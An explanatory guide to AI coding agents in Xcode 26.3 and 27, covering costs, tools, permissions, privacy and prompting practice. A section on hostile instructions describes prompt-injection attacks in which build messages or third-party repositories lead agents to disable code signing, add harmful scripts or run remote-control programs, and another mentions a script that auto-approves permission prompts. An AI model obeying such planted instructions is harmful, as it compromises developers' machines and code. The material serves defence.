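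At $1.25 a task, the $20 charged for Claude Pro would buy 16 tasks through the API. Someone who gives an agent only two or three tasks a week would probably spend less with an API key. The comparison is harder to make for heavier users, because Anthropic doesn't express its subscription limits in tokens.

The choice of model also affects how long a subscription's allowance lasts. In the forum thread *LLMs within Xcode*, a developer complained that Claude Agent in the second Xcode 27 beta defaulted to Opus 4.8 and used tokens too quickly. The developer couldn't find how to change the model because the option is in the agent's settings, not in the conversation. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, recommends smaller models for routine work and explains that the effort level controls how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads and how many steps it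 takes. Using a smaller model or a lower effort level can make an allowance last longer.

### How a setting used up five hours' allowance in two minutes

The developer who lost a five-hour allowance in two minutes with Claude Agent set to "Default" had a Claude Max plan and was using an Xcode 27 beta. The developer wrote in the July 2026 forum post *Choosing "Default" model in Claude Coding Intelligence Setting in Xcode* that the first version of Xcode 27 had not had the problem.

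The environment variable `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` selected Fable because it was set to `best`. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, `best` means Fable if the account has access to it, and Opus otherwise. Claude Code also has a `default` value that removes such an override, but selecting "Default" in Xcode evidently didn't have the same effect.

Using Fable probably doesn't fully explain why the allowance ran out so quickly. Anthropic charged twice as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5, and if the allowance shrinks at a similar rate, it would have lasted only about four minutes with Opus. The agent may have been sending very large requests or running several subagents at once, but this is a guess because the post includes no token counts.

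To avoid a repeat, developers can check for the variable before they first use Claude Agent. Running `launchctl getenv ANTHROPIC_MODEL` in Terminal shows whether apps opened from the Dock will inherit it, and `printenv ANTHROPIC_MODEL` shows whether it is set in the Terminal session itself. The variable can also appear under `env` in Claude Agent's `settings.json`, in `~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/ClaudeAgentConfig/`.

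If one of these contains `best` or `fable`, the safest fix is to remove the variable and restart Xcode. The command `launchctl unsetenv ANTHROPIC_MODEL` clears it for apps, but a startup script that sets it will set it again at the next login. Choosing Sonnet or Opus by name may also work, but the menu choice might not override the variable. After either change, it's worth checking the Claude account's usage page a minute or two into the first real task.

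## How an agent works through a task in Xcode

An agent in Xcode calls one tool after another, using each result to choose the next step. Apple's Landmarks demonstration is a good example because the task is small and the first build fails. The agent works from the developer's single request for WeatherKit data and a seven-day forecast in Liquid Glass.

### The weather forecast, step by step

Apple doesn't name the individual tools in the video. The right-hand column below is an inference from the tools that Xcode 26.3 offers.

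| What the agent does | Tools that fit the step |
|---|---|
| Breaks the request into smaller steps | None from Xcode |
| Looks through the project's files and structure | `XcodeLS`, `XcodeGrep`, `XcodeRead` |
| Searches Apple's documentation for Liquid Glass | `DocumentationSearch` |
| Adds the WeatherKit entitlement | `XcodeUpdate` or `XcodeWrite` |
| Writes a weather service class, a view of the current weather and the forecast overlay | `XcodeWrite`, `XcodeUpdate` |
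| Builds the project, which fails | `BuildProject` |
| Lists the errors and repairs the code | `GetBuildLog`, `XcodeUpdate`, then `BuildProject` again |
| Summarizes the changes | None |

Xcode displays the plan, a breakdown of the work, so the developer can follow along. In the video, the agent then starts reading the project without anyone approving the plan. It needs to find the screen that shows a landmark's title, because the current weather will appear under it. Presumably it also needs to find the landmark's coordinates, because WeatherKit requires a location.

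The WeatherKit entitlement is easy to overlook. Xcode 26.3 had no tool specifically for entitlements, so the agent probably edited the entitlements file as plain text. An app can still compile without this entitlement, so a successful build would not have caught the omission. The problem appears only when the running app requests a forecast from WeatherKit.

The three new files are probably the service class and the two pieces of interface. Together they contain more than 400 lines, and Apple doesn't say which ones broke the first build. After the repair and the summary, the presenter opens the app, finds the weather under the landmark's title and taps it to see the forecast. The narration doesn't mention the agent running a test or looking at a preview, so the build is the only stated evidence the agent had that the feature worked.

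Apple picked a favorable case. Landmarks is a public sample app, so the model may well have seen its code in training. The request also names the framework to use. The video lasts only 4 minutes and 23 seconds, including the introduction, so Apple probably cut much of the waiting. An old app with its own networking code and few comments would be a harder test.

### The loop behind the steps

Each step that uses a tool is one pass through the agent's loop, in which the model calls the tool and receives a result. A failed build is a result like any other, and the model normally responds by fetching the errors.

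The agent doesn't have to read, write, build and repair in that order. The model chooses each call, so the steps can differ when the same request is repeated. It can also choose the wrong tool. The developer Gui Rambo, quoted by Tsai, found that agents in 26.3 sometimes "forget" they are in Xcode and try terminal commands for jobs as simple as reading a file. Telling them to use Xcode's tools usually fixed this.

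The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool. Anthropic says Claude continues until the task is complete or it needs the user's input. The model itself judges whether the task is complete, so it may stop after a successful build without running the project's tests.

An agent that seems stuck may be waiting for the developer to answer a question, such as whether it can use a command-line tool. According to Apple's *Writing code with intelligence in Xcode*, the Assistant Activity button in the toolbar spins during a response and shows a warning icon when the agent needs an answer. The question appears in the transcript, and the agent can't continue without a reply.

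Xcode 27 also lets the developer send a message while the agent is working. In Apple's *Xcode, agents, and you*, an engineer does this to ask for ideas about which workout statistics an app should show. Xcode queues the message until the agent finishes what it is doing, so the Stop button is a better way to halt an agent that has started editing the wrong files.

Some tasks involve several loops at once. In the same session, an engineer asks for the app to be translated into Filipino, and the main agent divides the work among subagents. Each subagent finds and translates the strings in its part of the app. Meanwhile, in a second conversation, an agent adds labels to the buttons for VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader.

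### The tools in Xcode 26.3

The 20 tools of the first version, which external agents can call too, fall into seven groups.

| Group | Tools | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Files | `XcodeLS`, `XcodeGlob`, `XcodeGrep`, `XcodeRead`, `XcodeWrite`, `XcodeUpdate`, `XcodeMakeDir`, `XcodeMV`, `XcodeRM` | List, find, search, read, create, edit, move and delete files and folders |
| Build and test | `BuildProject`, `GetBuildLog`, `GetTestList`, `RunAllTests`, `RunSomeTests` | Build the app, retrieve messages from the build, list and run tests |
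| Diagnostics | `XcodeListNavigatorIssues`, `XcodeRefreshCodeIssuesInFile` | List problems in the project or in one file |
| Documentation | `DocumentationSearch` | Search Apple's documentation |
| Code snippets | `ExecuteSnippet` | Run a few lines of Swift and return what they print |
| Previews | `RenderPreview` | Return a picture of a piece of interface |
| Windows | `XcodeListWindows` | Identify the open project |

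The file tools work on the project as Xcode organizes it, which can differ from the folders on disk. When `XcodeWrite` creates a file, it also adds it to the project, which matters because a Swift file in the right folder isn't necessarily part of the app. `XcodeUpdate` replaces a passage in an existing file, and the agent has to supply the exact text being replaced.

These tools return a limited amount at a time. `XcodeRead` returns up to 600 lines by default, and a full listing from `XcodeLS` stops after 100. An agent therefore needs several calls to read all of a 2,000-line file. If it starts editing after the first call, it may duplicate a function near the end that it hasn't read.

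`ExecuteSnippet` is useful for checking small things that a build can't. The snippet runs in the context of a particular source file and can use that file's private functions. Suppose the weather code contains a function that turns a date into "Mon" or "Tue". The agent could call it with a known date and print the result, without launching the app or writing a permanent test.

`XcodeRefreshCodeIssuesInFile` returns the compiler's current diagnostics for one file, which helps after a small edit. `XcodeListNavigatorIssues` covers the whole project, including problems fetching external code packages. The *Xcode IDE MCP Bridge Plan* is a design document for XcodeBuildMCP, a separate tool that builds apps from the command line. It lists both diagnostic tools, previews, documentation search and snippets among the functions that Apple's command-line build program lacks.

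### Why a structured error is easier to act on

Suppose the forecast view uses a name that doesn't exist. In a terminal, the compiler might print this invented but typical line:

`/Users/ana/Landmarks/ForecastView.swift:42:18: error: cannot find 'dailyForecast' in scope`

Through Xcode's tools, the agent gets the same information in separate fields:

- **File:** `Landmarks/ForecastView.swift`
- **Line:** 42
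- **Severity:** error
- **Message:** cannot find 'dailyForecast' in scope

The agent can pass the file straight to `XcodeRead`, ask for the lines around 42 and repair the name with `XcodeUpdate`.

The difference is small for this single line, which any current model can interpret. It matters more when the line is in a long log with compiler commands and warnings about unrelated files. By default, `GetBuildLog` returns only errors. The agent can also request warnings or remarks, and can filter the messages by file or wording.

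A long log also costs money, because the harness resends it with every later call. Suppose a raw log takes 20,000 tokens and the agent makes ten more calls. At the October prices for Claude Opus 5.5, processing the log once costs 10 cents and rereading it from the cache ten times costs another 4 cents. A structured error of 100 tokens would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Some harnesses shorten long output automatically, which saves tokens but risks cutting out the error.

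A structured error still describes only what the compiler detected. If line 42 uses a variable that someone deleted by mistake in another file, the agent may declare a new variable at line 42 instead of restoring the old one, and the project will build with either fix.

### What Apple adds to the agent's instructions

A model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the developer's request. Anthropic and OpenAI supply their own for their agents, and Apple adds more instructions when an agent runs in Xcode. Apple stores these additions as readable files inside the application. The developer Artem Novichkov published copies from 26.3 soon after the release candidate came out, as Tsai noted.

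One file, `AgentSystemPromptAddition`, covers Xcode's tools, documentation search and the style of code Apple wants. Another supplies the structure of the project and information about its files. Apple says that agents can also see which files are open and what the developer has selected, so a request such as "simplify this function" can work without naming the function. Anyone who wants to read the prompts for their own version can look in this folder inside Xcode 26.3:

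`Xcode.app/Contents/PlugIns/IDEIntelligenceChat.framework/Versions/A/Resources`

The best-known instruction is to avoid Combine, Apple's framework for handling values that arrive over time, such as keystrokes or network responses. The agent is supposed to prefer Swift's `async` and `await`, which let code pause for a result and then continue. Novichkov concluded that Combine was "officially dead". Tsai was more careful, noting that Apple hasn't deprecated the framework but obviously doesn't prefer it for new development.

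An earlier prompt, for the chat assistant in Xcode 26, said that the model should generally prefer Swift's newer features to Combine but be flexible if the user's code or words suggest another preference, according to a copy on Promptz, a site for sharing prompts. The sentence that Novichkov quotes from the agent prompt has no such exception. In an app that already relies on Combine, an agent following that instruction could add a feature in a different style from the existing code. The developer may want that, but it is worth deciding before the agent starts.

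The older prompt also favors Swift Testing, Apple's newer testing framework, over XCTest unless the user asks otherwise. Because of preferences like these, an agent's code can look more modern than the rest of the project.

Apple also included 20 guides to recent technologies. Four cover Liquid Glass, one each for SwiftUI, UIKit, AppKit (the Mac's older interface framework) and widgets. Others cover Foundation Models, 3D charts and changes to in-app purchases. According to Tietze's *Xcode 26 LLM Markdown Summaries Are Actually Useful for Humans*, the guides are meant to fill in what training data covers poorly. Training data made up mostly of older code will contain thousands of ordinary Swift arrays but few examples of `InlineArray`, a new fixed-size type. The guide recommends it only for collections that never change size.

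Tietze thought a language model had probably written the guides, though his only evidence was their inconsistent tone, and he hoped that someone had checked them for errors. An agent is likely to follow a mistake in a guide, so a surprising choice in code for a new framework may be worth checking against Apple's documentation.

In Xcode 27, Apple supplies some of this advice as skills. Vaughan lists seven, including ones for current SwiftUI practice, modernizing UIKit apps, updating tests and reviewing security settings. Others cover planning and translation. Apple's *Extending and customizing agents* explains that Xcode applies skills according to the prompt, so it uses the localization steps when asked to translate part of an app. Typing a slash in the message field shows the available skills.

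### How documentation search fits in

The guides can't cover every function in Apple's frameworks, so the agent also has `DocumentationSearch`. It matches by meaning as well as wording, and the agent can restrict a search to particular frameworks. A query about showing several days of weather could find the right page even if the page calls this a "forecast".

The narration of the Landmarks video mentions a search for Liquid Glass but none for WeatherKit. WeatherKit is several years older, and the model's built-in knowledge of it may have been enough. In Apple's Xcode 27 session, an engineer asks how to show tables in SwiftUI, and the search again starts without a separate instruction. Apple's reason for the search is that a model's built-in knowledge might not include the latest frameworks.

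The model still decides whether to search, and it may use a function without looking it up, even when its information about that function is wrong. The build will catch an invented function name, but it won't catch a mistake about what a real function does, such as treating the temperatures it returns as Celsius when they are in Fahrenheit.

### Checking the interface with previews

The agent calls `RenderPreview` with the name of a file, and with a number if the file contains several previews. Xcode builds the code, draws the interface and returns a picture. The model can check the picture for cut-off text or a missing button, edit the code and request another. Anthropic recommends this especially for SwiftUI views and says it brings the first attempt "much closer to developers' design intent", but its announcement contains no measurements.

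In Apple's newer session, an engineer draws a line chart on an iPad and sends the sketch to the agent. The agent adds a chart to the workout app and renders a preview to compare with the drawing. The sketch shows the layout more precisely than text alone would, and the agent couldn't see its result without the preview.

The preview is a single still picture of the screen on the selected device. In the session, the agent checks the new screen on an iPhone, and an engineer then opens an iPad simulator himself to see the tables. Later, a colleague asks the agent to make the chart fade in. A still picture can show the chart after the animation, but not whether the animation ran or was smooth.

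Previews also often use made-up data. Apple's agent drew its first charts with artificial workouts, which was sensible for comparing designs. But a preview of the Landmarks forecast could show seven days of made-up weather while the real request to WeatherKit failed. It helps to include very long place names and missing temperatures in the sample data, since ordinary values rarely reveal layout problems.

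Tests can check some things that a picture can't show. In the same session, the agent writes and runs 12 tests, all of which pass, and the presenter says that "we can know with confidence that the insights view is reliable". That claim is too strong, because he had asked for tests of changes to the data models, which provide little evidence about the screen itself. The agent also wrote both the code and the tests, so if it had misunderstood how to count a workout, it could have made the same mistake in both.

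### What Xcode 27 added

In Xcode 26.3, an agent could build and test an app and see still previews, but it had no Xcode tool for launching the whole app and using it. Xcode 27 added this ability. *What's New in Xcode 27 MCP Bridge* (Lemeden, 2026) lists 48 tools in the first beta, up from 21 in the previous version. The general release had 54, according to Glama's *XcodeMCPWrapper*, the page for a program that connects outside agents to Xcode. Vaughan's article on Xcode 27 still gives 20, which seems to be the count for 26.3.

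The simulator tools make the biggest difference to what an agent can check. The agent starts a session, installs the app and then sends taps, swipes, text or orientation changes. After each action it gets a screenshot and a description of the elements on screen and their positions. Lemeden advises taking tap coordinates from that description, not the screenshot. The same tools work with a physical iPhone or iPad.

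With Landmarks, the agent could now open a national park, tap the weather and read the forecast, then do the same for a mountain range in another country. Identical forecasts would suggest that the app was using one location for every landmark, a fault that neither the build nor a preview with sample data would reveal. The agent still has to think of this check, or the developer has to ask for it.

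The debugger tools help when the app runs but behaves wrongly. `RunProject` launches it, `GetConsoleOutput` retrieves the messages it prints, and `InvokeDebuggerCommand` sends commands to LLDB, Xcode's debugger. The agent can pause the app at a chosen line and inspect a variable's value. If the forecast is empty, for instance, it can find out whether WeatherKit returned no data or the view failed to display the data it received. Lemeden notes that the agent and the developer share one debugging session, so a developer who is using the debugger may see the app pause unexpectedly.

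Other tools change how Xcode builds the app. An agent can read and edit build settings, switch to another simulated device and add entitlements with `AddEntitlement`. Previously, agents had to change some of these by editing the project's configuration files as text, where a misplaced character can stop the project from opening. Lemeden says agents should always use the new tools for build settings. A separate tool handles privacy descriptions, such as the sentence an app displays when it asks for the user's location.

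Xcode 27 can also give an agent information from people who use the app. It can retrieve the crashes that affected the most devices in the last 14 days, along with their logs, or reports of slow launches and heavy battery use. This could help with faults that the developer has never reproduced. An app that isn't yet on the App Store or in beta testing won't have these reports.

Planning also became more formal. With the `/plan` command, the agent reads the project and asks questions without changing any code. Apple's *What's new in Xcode 27* shows the developer reading the plan and giving feedback before the work begins. The release notes quoted in Tsai's *Xcode 27 Announced* (2026) describe plans as editable documents next to the conversation. For the weather feature, the developer could use the plan to settle where the forecast appears and what the app shows without a connection, before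 the agent writes 400 lines that might need rewriting.

A few old tool names disappeared. `RunCodeSnippet` replaced `ExecuteSnippet`, and `XcodeListWorkspaces` replaced `XcodeListWindows`. `XcodeListNavigatorIssues` is missing from the list for the general release. Developers who used any of the old names in a project's instructions for agents should update those instructions after moving to Xcode 27.

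## Controlling what an agent may read, run and send

An agent that can edit and run an app can also damage other things on the same Mac, and much of what it reads goes to the model provider. A developer can limit these risks through Xcode, macOS and the provider's terms. Xcode keeps a list of commands and tools that an agent may use, and macOS controls which programs may open folders such as Desktop and Documents. Once code leaves the Mac, only the provider's terms determine what happens to it.

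Each level of control covers different risks. Refusing a command doesn't stop an agent from sending a file it has already read, and a good contract with OpenAI won't stop Codex from deleting a folder.

### Xcode's permissions

Apple first documented the permissions system with the second release candidate of Xcode 26.3. The first candidate probably had some safeguards too, although Rui Carmo, a blogger whom Tsai quotes, wrote that it arrived "without the usual guardrails". Apple's *Intelligence in Xcode & Privacy*, dated 3 February, already says that Xcode asks the developer each time an outside agent requests access.

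According to the notes, Xcode provides control over "external agentic coding tools". Here "external" probably means made by another company and includes the built-in agents, since the settings are under Agents in Xcode.

An Apple engineer explained the system in the forum thread *Agentic Coding and Privacy*. Xcode comes with a set of allowed tools that Apple considers relatively safe, and the developer can add or remove entries. Anything the developer approves during a conversation joins the list too, so it can grow without anyone opening the settings. To inspect or change it:

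1. Choose Xcode > Settings, select Intelligence and click the Permissions row under Agents in Xcode.
2. Read the entries under Allowed Commands and Allowed Tools.
3. To allow a command, click the Add button (+) under Allowed Commands, type the command and press Return.
4. To withdraw access, select the command or tool and click the Remove button (-).

Removing a command from the allowed list seems to make Xcode ask for approval again rather than ban the command. According to Xcode's instructions to Gemini, the user may have to approve every `ls` or `find`, two commands that list files. Apple describes no separate list of forbidden commands, so the developer has to refuse an unwanted command each time Xcode asks.

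Apple also doesn't explain how Xcode matches a command against the list. A developer who allows `git` should assume this covers `git push`, which uploads code, as well as the harmless `git status`.

Emptying the list is a bad idea. In *Xcode 27 Beta 1*, a developer using Gemini removed every entry, expecting only more prompts. The agent then couldn't read the files of a library project, although it still worked in an ordinary app. Allowing `ls` again didn't help, reinstalling didn't restore the original entries, and the developer found no reset button. This was an early beta and nobody confirmed the cause, but it's worth taking a screenshot of both lists before changing them.

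The lists need another review after an upgrade to Xcode 27, because its new tools can change entitlements and build settings. Plug-ins are also worth reviewing, and the installation sheet lets the developer choose which components to install.

### Does the developer have "full control"?

Xcode automatically gives any agent it launches access to the project and to Xcode's functions. Only agents launched by other programs have to request access. AppleInsider says that agents "must request explicit access to project resources" and that developers keep full control over what the agents may do, but Apple's documents don't support either claim for the built-in agents.

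Apple's privacy notice lists "arbitrary code execution" among those functions. The developer who started the forum thread worried that this meant a backdoor to the Mac. The engineer replied that agents can run code in two ways, and that the permission list governs only one of them, command-line tools.

The other is the project itself. An agent writes code and then runs the tests, so the Mac executes code that the developer may never have read. For example, a test meant to clear a temporary folder could have the wrong path and delete real files, without the agent ever requesting the `rm` command. A project can also contain scripts that Xcode runs during a build, so an agent that can edit the project may be able to run a command that way.

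Xcode won't start an agent if Xcode itself is running with unusually high privileges. Beyond that, the engineer said, developers have to be prepared to trust the agent's code and shouldn't give the app more privileges than it needs. The engineer warned that blocking every command makes agents much less useful, and suggested trying them first on a new project in a clean environment.

### Folders that macOS protects

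macOS asks for permission before a program opens Desktop, Documents or Downloads. The user test in *Workarounds for Xcode previews errors* shows this happening to Xcode itself, with a project in Documents. A built-in agent is a separate program, so macOS can ask about it even if Xcode already has access.

In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, the developer drewolbrich describes refusing the request for Desktop access when it first appeared. After that, Claude Agent couldn't read files on the Desktop, but the Claude chat model could still read them as attachments. Refusing the agent access to a folder therefore doesn't keep the folder's contents from the same company's chat model.

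Apple listed this as a known issue and, according to iClarified, it remained in the final release of 26.3. The official remedy is to change the permission in System Settings, but Claude Agent didn't appear there for the developer drewolbrich, who had to delete the agent's entries from the database where macOS stores these decisions. Moving the project to another folder is much easier.

That remedy also shows how little this protection covers. If moving a project out of Documents gives the agent access, macOS isn't confining the agent to the project. For instance, the keys a developer uses to log in to servers are usually in a hidden folder called `.ssh`, outside the three folders that Apple names.

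Xcode 27 may have a further restriction. A developer reported in *Xcode 27 disabling MCP server after startup* that an added MCP server could write its database only inside the project's workspace or in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. Ordinary file operations elsewhere still worked, and Apple asked for details without saying whether the limit was deliberate, so I wouldn't rely on it for protection.

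### What leaves the Mac

Xcode sends nothing to a provider until the developer enables a model, because none is on by default. After that, a request can give the provider access to source code and other project files. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the agent sends the provider the prompt, every file it reads and every build error it receives.

In Xcode 27, a conversation with an agent can include information about other people, such as crash logs from users' devices. If the app prints a customer's email address during testing, the address may end up in the conversation.

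What the provider may do with all this depends on how the developer connects:

| Connection | What Apple's privacy notice says |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT without an account | OpenAI may not train on requests, and may not store requests or replies unless the law requires it |
| ChatGPT with an account | The account's settings and OpenAI's policies apply; OpenAI may log requests, attachments and session history and train on them |
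| Claude or another chat provider | The provider's policies apply; it may log and train on the data |
| Codex, Claude Agent or another agent | The agent's own terms and privacy policy apply |

Signing in can therefore reduce a ChatGPT user's privacy. Xcode also hides the developer's IP address from ChatGPT and sends only an approximate location, along with details such as the time zone and type of device. Apple says that none of these limits apply to Codex.

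Apple's notice says that a provider "may train" on code. Whether it does depends on the provider's terms, and the notice doesn't distinguish between consumer and business accounts. Xcode links to an agent's terms and privacy policy at the bottom of that agent's settings. A team should find the version for its own plan and check whether the provider trains on code, whether an administrator can turn that off and how long the provider keeps conversations. The account each person uses also matters, because if an employee signs in to ChatGPT with a personal account, that account's settings apply to the company's code.

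Apple collects limited data, such as the number of requests and their approximate size. Xcode stores the conversations on the Mac, where the developer can delete them, but Apple doesn't say that deleting them also removes the provider's copy.

### Approving commands by habit

A permission prompt is useful only if someone reads it. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that researchers warn against relying on human approval because repeated requests cause "prompt fatigue", a loss of attention. The prompts Xcode shows when an external agent connects have already had this effect. In *Reducing the friction of using Xcode's MCP bridge from external coding agents*, oozoofrog complained that they kept interrupting the work. In *Using Xcode MCP with Claude Code*, Saidi (2026) points readers to a script that clicks Allow for them.

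Such a script removes the protection the prompt provides. It is better to allow a few harmless commands permanently, so that the remaining prompts are rare enough to read. If a request is long or contains an unfamiliar web address, the developer can refuse and ask the agent to explain it.

### Secrets in project files

Suppose a developer has pasted the secret key for a payment service into `Config.swift`. While fixing a login error, the agent searches the project for "key". The matching line becomes part of the conversation, which the harness sends to the provider with each later call. Telling Git to ignore the file doesn't help, because it is still on the disk.

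Apple's permission settings cover commands and tools but can't exclude individual files. Developers can work around this by keeping real keys out of the project and using test keys that can't charge anyone. If an agent has already read a real key, deleting it from the file isn't enough, and the developer should replace the key at the service that issued it.

### Hostile instructions in text the agent reads

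A model receives both the developer's request and the contents of a file as text, and it can mistake text in the file for part of the request. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions where an agent will read them.

In *Security Advisory*, joergmichno warned the makers of XcodeBuildMCP, the independent build tool, that a malicious code package could put instructions for the agent in its warnings or error messages. The agent reads these messages after a build and might follow the instructions, for example by turning off code signing or adding a harmful script to the project. The advisory describes a possible attack and doesn't concern Apple's own tools. But Apple's `GetBuildLog` also passes compiler messages to the model, so it presumably carries the same risk.

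Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on the terminal agents. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that only required the user to ask Claude Code or Codex to assess a third-party library. Instructions in the library let the attacker run code on the user's computer. Mozilla's 0DIN team used a repository with no obviously malicious code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch and run a program that gave the attacker remote control.

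These tests didn't use Xcode, but they are relevant because Claude Agent runs on the same harness as Claude Code. Xcode's permissions might have interrupted the attack at some point. The command list helps most when the hostile text tells the agent to download something, because the developer then has a chance to refuse. It helps much less if the agent puts the harmful step in a test or a build script. For an unfamiliar project, a separate macOS account with no valuable files or keys is better protection.

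### Security advisories

Apple's *About the security content of Xcode 26.4* (2026) lists fixes for flaws in the simulator and in `otool`, a program for examining compiled code. The simulator flaw could let an app read any file on the Mac with the system's highest privileges. This is a good reason to upgrade from 26.3, because developers run agent-written apps in the simulator. Apple's published fixes don't mention an attack through the coding assistant.

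Xcode 27 fixed several more flaws, including two that could let an app escape the sandbox that normally restricts it. The summaries in stack.watch's *Apple Xcode* don't name the affected components, so it's unclear whether any of the flaws involve agents.

The agents have had their own vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-59536* (Jerry, 2026) describes flaws in how Claude Code handles configuration, which Check Point Research disclosed in February. It also describes a related flaw that could expose an API key by redirecting requests through a proxy. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reported serious flaws in workflows built on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, for which all three companies released mitigations. It's unclear whether any of these flaws affected the versions in Xcode. Xcode may not have a fix on the day an agent's maker announces it, because a built-in agent can lag behind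 the terminal version.

### A permission set for a cautious team

The following settings suit a team that wants agents to edit, build and test an app but has customer data or valuable code to protect. They are a suggestion and don't come from Apple.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Commands to allow permanently | `pwd` and `ls`, which show the current folder and list files |
| Commands to approve each time | `git`, `grep`, `head`, `tail`, `find` |
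| Commands to refuse unless someone has checked the whole line | `rm`, `curl`, `ssh`, `sudo`, and anything that starts Python or another shell |
| Tools | Keep Xcode's file, build, test and documentation tools; remove web search and web fetching |
| Folders | Keep the project outside Desktop, Documents and Downloads, and refuse the agent access to all three |
| Mac account | A separate account without administrator rights |
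| Keys and data | Test keys and invented customers only |
| Provider account | A company account whose terms someone has read |
| Plug-ins | Only those the team has reviewed |

Some of these commands look safer than they are. `grep` can read files outside the project, and `find` can delete the files it finds. The agent rarely needs either, because `XcodeGrep` and `XcodeGlob` can search text and find files within the project. Removing the web tools is more limiting, because the agent can no longer look up a library that Apple's documentation doesn't cover, though the developer can paste in the relevant page.

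A team can check the settings in a minute with two tests. The first is to ask the agent to run `date`, which prints the date and isn't on the list of allowed commands. Xcode should show an approval prompt first. The second is to put a text file with no private content on the Desktop and ask the agent to read it, which should fail. Each agent needs its own tests because macOS treats them as separate programs. An external agent runs its terminal commands outside Xcode, so the team has to set those permissions in the agent itself.

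### Turning the coding assistant off

A company that doesn't want its code to reach outside providers can disable the coding assistant on the Macs it manages. Apple requires macOS 26 and a supervised Mac, meaning one over which the company has extra management rights. The administrator installs a configuration profile whose Xcode section contains these lines:

```xml
<key>PayloadType</key>
<string>com.apple.dt.Xcode</string>
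<key>CodingAssistantAllowExternalIntegrations</key>
<false/>
```

In the Japanese article *Xcode 26のIntelligenceを無効にする方法* ("How to disable Intelligence in Xcode 26"), a developer installed a homemade profile with this key and confirmed that it turned off Xcode's Intelligence features. One reason the article gives for disabling them is that providers might train on code from people who use the features without signing in. Apple's notice rules that out for ChatGPT, but the concern is reasonable for personal accounts.

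Apple describes the key as turning off the whole assistant, so it probably blocks local models too, and a company that wants to allow only one approved provider needs another method. Apple has separate restrictions for the outside services that Siri uses, such as ChatGPT, but these probably don't control Xcode.

The key also doesn't block Claude Code or Codex in Terminal, where either can read the same source files without Xcode. To keep code away from outside providers altogether, the company has to control which programs developers can install or which addresses the Macs can reach.

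## Giving an agent a task and reviewing what it did

An agent with sensible permissions can still misunderstand a request, or carry it out and break something else. Most of what a developer can do about this comes before the agent's first edit and after its last one. For a feature in an existing app, a careful procedure in Xcode 27 looks like this:

1. Commit the current code to Git.
2. Start a new conversation, and state the goal and the test of success.
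3. Name the files the agent should read and the ones it may change. Typing `@` in the message field brings up the project's files and symbols.
4. Type `/plan` and ask for a plan.
5. Correct the plan, then approve it.
6. Let the agent build and test.
7. Read the changes, starting where a mistake would do the most harm.
8. Commit the result or roll it back.

Git records versions of a project, and a commit is one saved version. Committing before giving the agent a task keeps its edits separate from the developer's own half-finished work, which would otherwise appear in the same comparison. Xcode's rollback feature also needs a Git repository. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence for Beginners Group Lab*, a question session with the Xcode team, one panelist mentioned having met many solo developers who thought Git was only for teams.

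A small fix doesn't need all eight steps. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, recommends skipping the plan if you could describe the whole change in one sentence.

### A weak and a strong prompt

Suppose the Landmarks app shows its forecast only in Celsius and the developer wants to offer Fahrenheit as well. A weak prompt would be:

> Let people switch the forecast to Fahrenheit.

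A current model will probably produce something that works, but it has to guess at everything the developer left out. OpenAI recommends including four things in a prompt for Codex: the goal, the context, the constraints and what should be true when the task is done. With invented file names, that could give:

> Goal: Add a Celsius/Fahrenheit picker to the seven-day forecast that changes every temperature on that screen.
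>
> Context: The screen is in @ForecastView.swift. Copy the style of the picker in @MapOptionsView.swift.
>
> Constraints: Change only ForecastView.swift and add one new test file. Convert temperatures for display only. Start with the unit for the device's region, then remember the user's choice. If you need to change any other file, stop and ask.
>
> Done when: All existing tests pass, new tests show that 0 °C appears as 32 °F and 20 °C as 68 °F, and you have shown me a preview in each unit.

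| Left open by the weak prompt | What the agent might do | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the control goes | Add a settings screen | The goal names the forecast screen |
| How to get the other unit | Request the forecast again at every tap | Conversion for display only |
| Which unit comes first | Show Celsius to everyone | The region's unit |
| What happens at the next launch | Go back to the first unit | The app remembers the choice |
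| Which files may change | Reorganize the weather service | One existing file and one new one |
| When to stop | Finish after a successful build | The tests and the two previews |

The prompt needs both test temperatures. Code that only added 32 would turn 0 into 32 and pass the first test, but turn 20 into 52 and fail the second.

The strong prompt still misses one temperature. In Apple's version of the app, the current weather also appears under the landmark's title, in a separate view. An agent that respects the limit on files will leave that temperature in Celsius, so a user could see 20° there and 68° in the forecast. The developer assumed, without noticing, that "the forecast" covered all the weather in the app.

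According to Apple's engineers, an agent fails most subtly when the developer takes something for granted and leaves it out of the request. One of them asks the agent to list all its assumptions before it starts. Another writes an outline of the code by hand, declaring the main types and leaving comments where the rest should go. The agent then fills in the gaps. This takes longer than a written request but leaves much less of the structure to guesswork.

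A developer who doesn't yet know what a feature should look like is better off asking for several designs than writing a narrow prompt. Crosley's *Xcode 27 Went Agentic* describes an Apple design session about an app for book clubs. A vague request for an interface produced one arbitrary layout, and the designer risked becoming attached to it. A better prompt listed the features, described the mood and asked for several variations, each with its own named preview. It produced ten designs, and the designer could tell the agent which parts to combine.

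### Planning before the first edit

Xcode 27 enters plan mode when the developer types `/plan` or asks for a plan in an ordinary prompt. The developer can edit the plan or comment on parts of it before letting the agent change any code. To leave plan mode, the developer types `/exit` and chooses `/exit-plan`.

For the temperature picker, the plan should list the files the agent intends to change, so the developer can see if the view under the landmark's title is missing. The developer can also check the plan for changes to stored data, new permissions, added code packages and the tests the agent intends to write. A wrong line in the plan takes seconds to correct before the agent has built anything on it.

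In the session on the workout app, Apple's engineers asked the agent for a walkthrough of the data models and screens before planning a new feature. They had the agent save the walkthrough as two documents inside the project and referred to both when planning. After writing the code, the agent updated the documents. This means the agent doesn't have to explore the whole project again in later conversations, though any mistake in the documents will mislead it there too.

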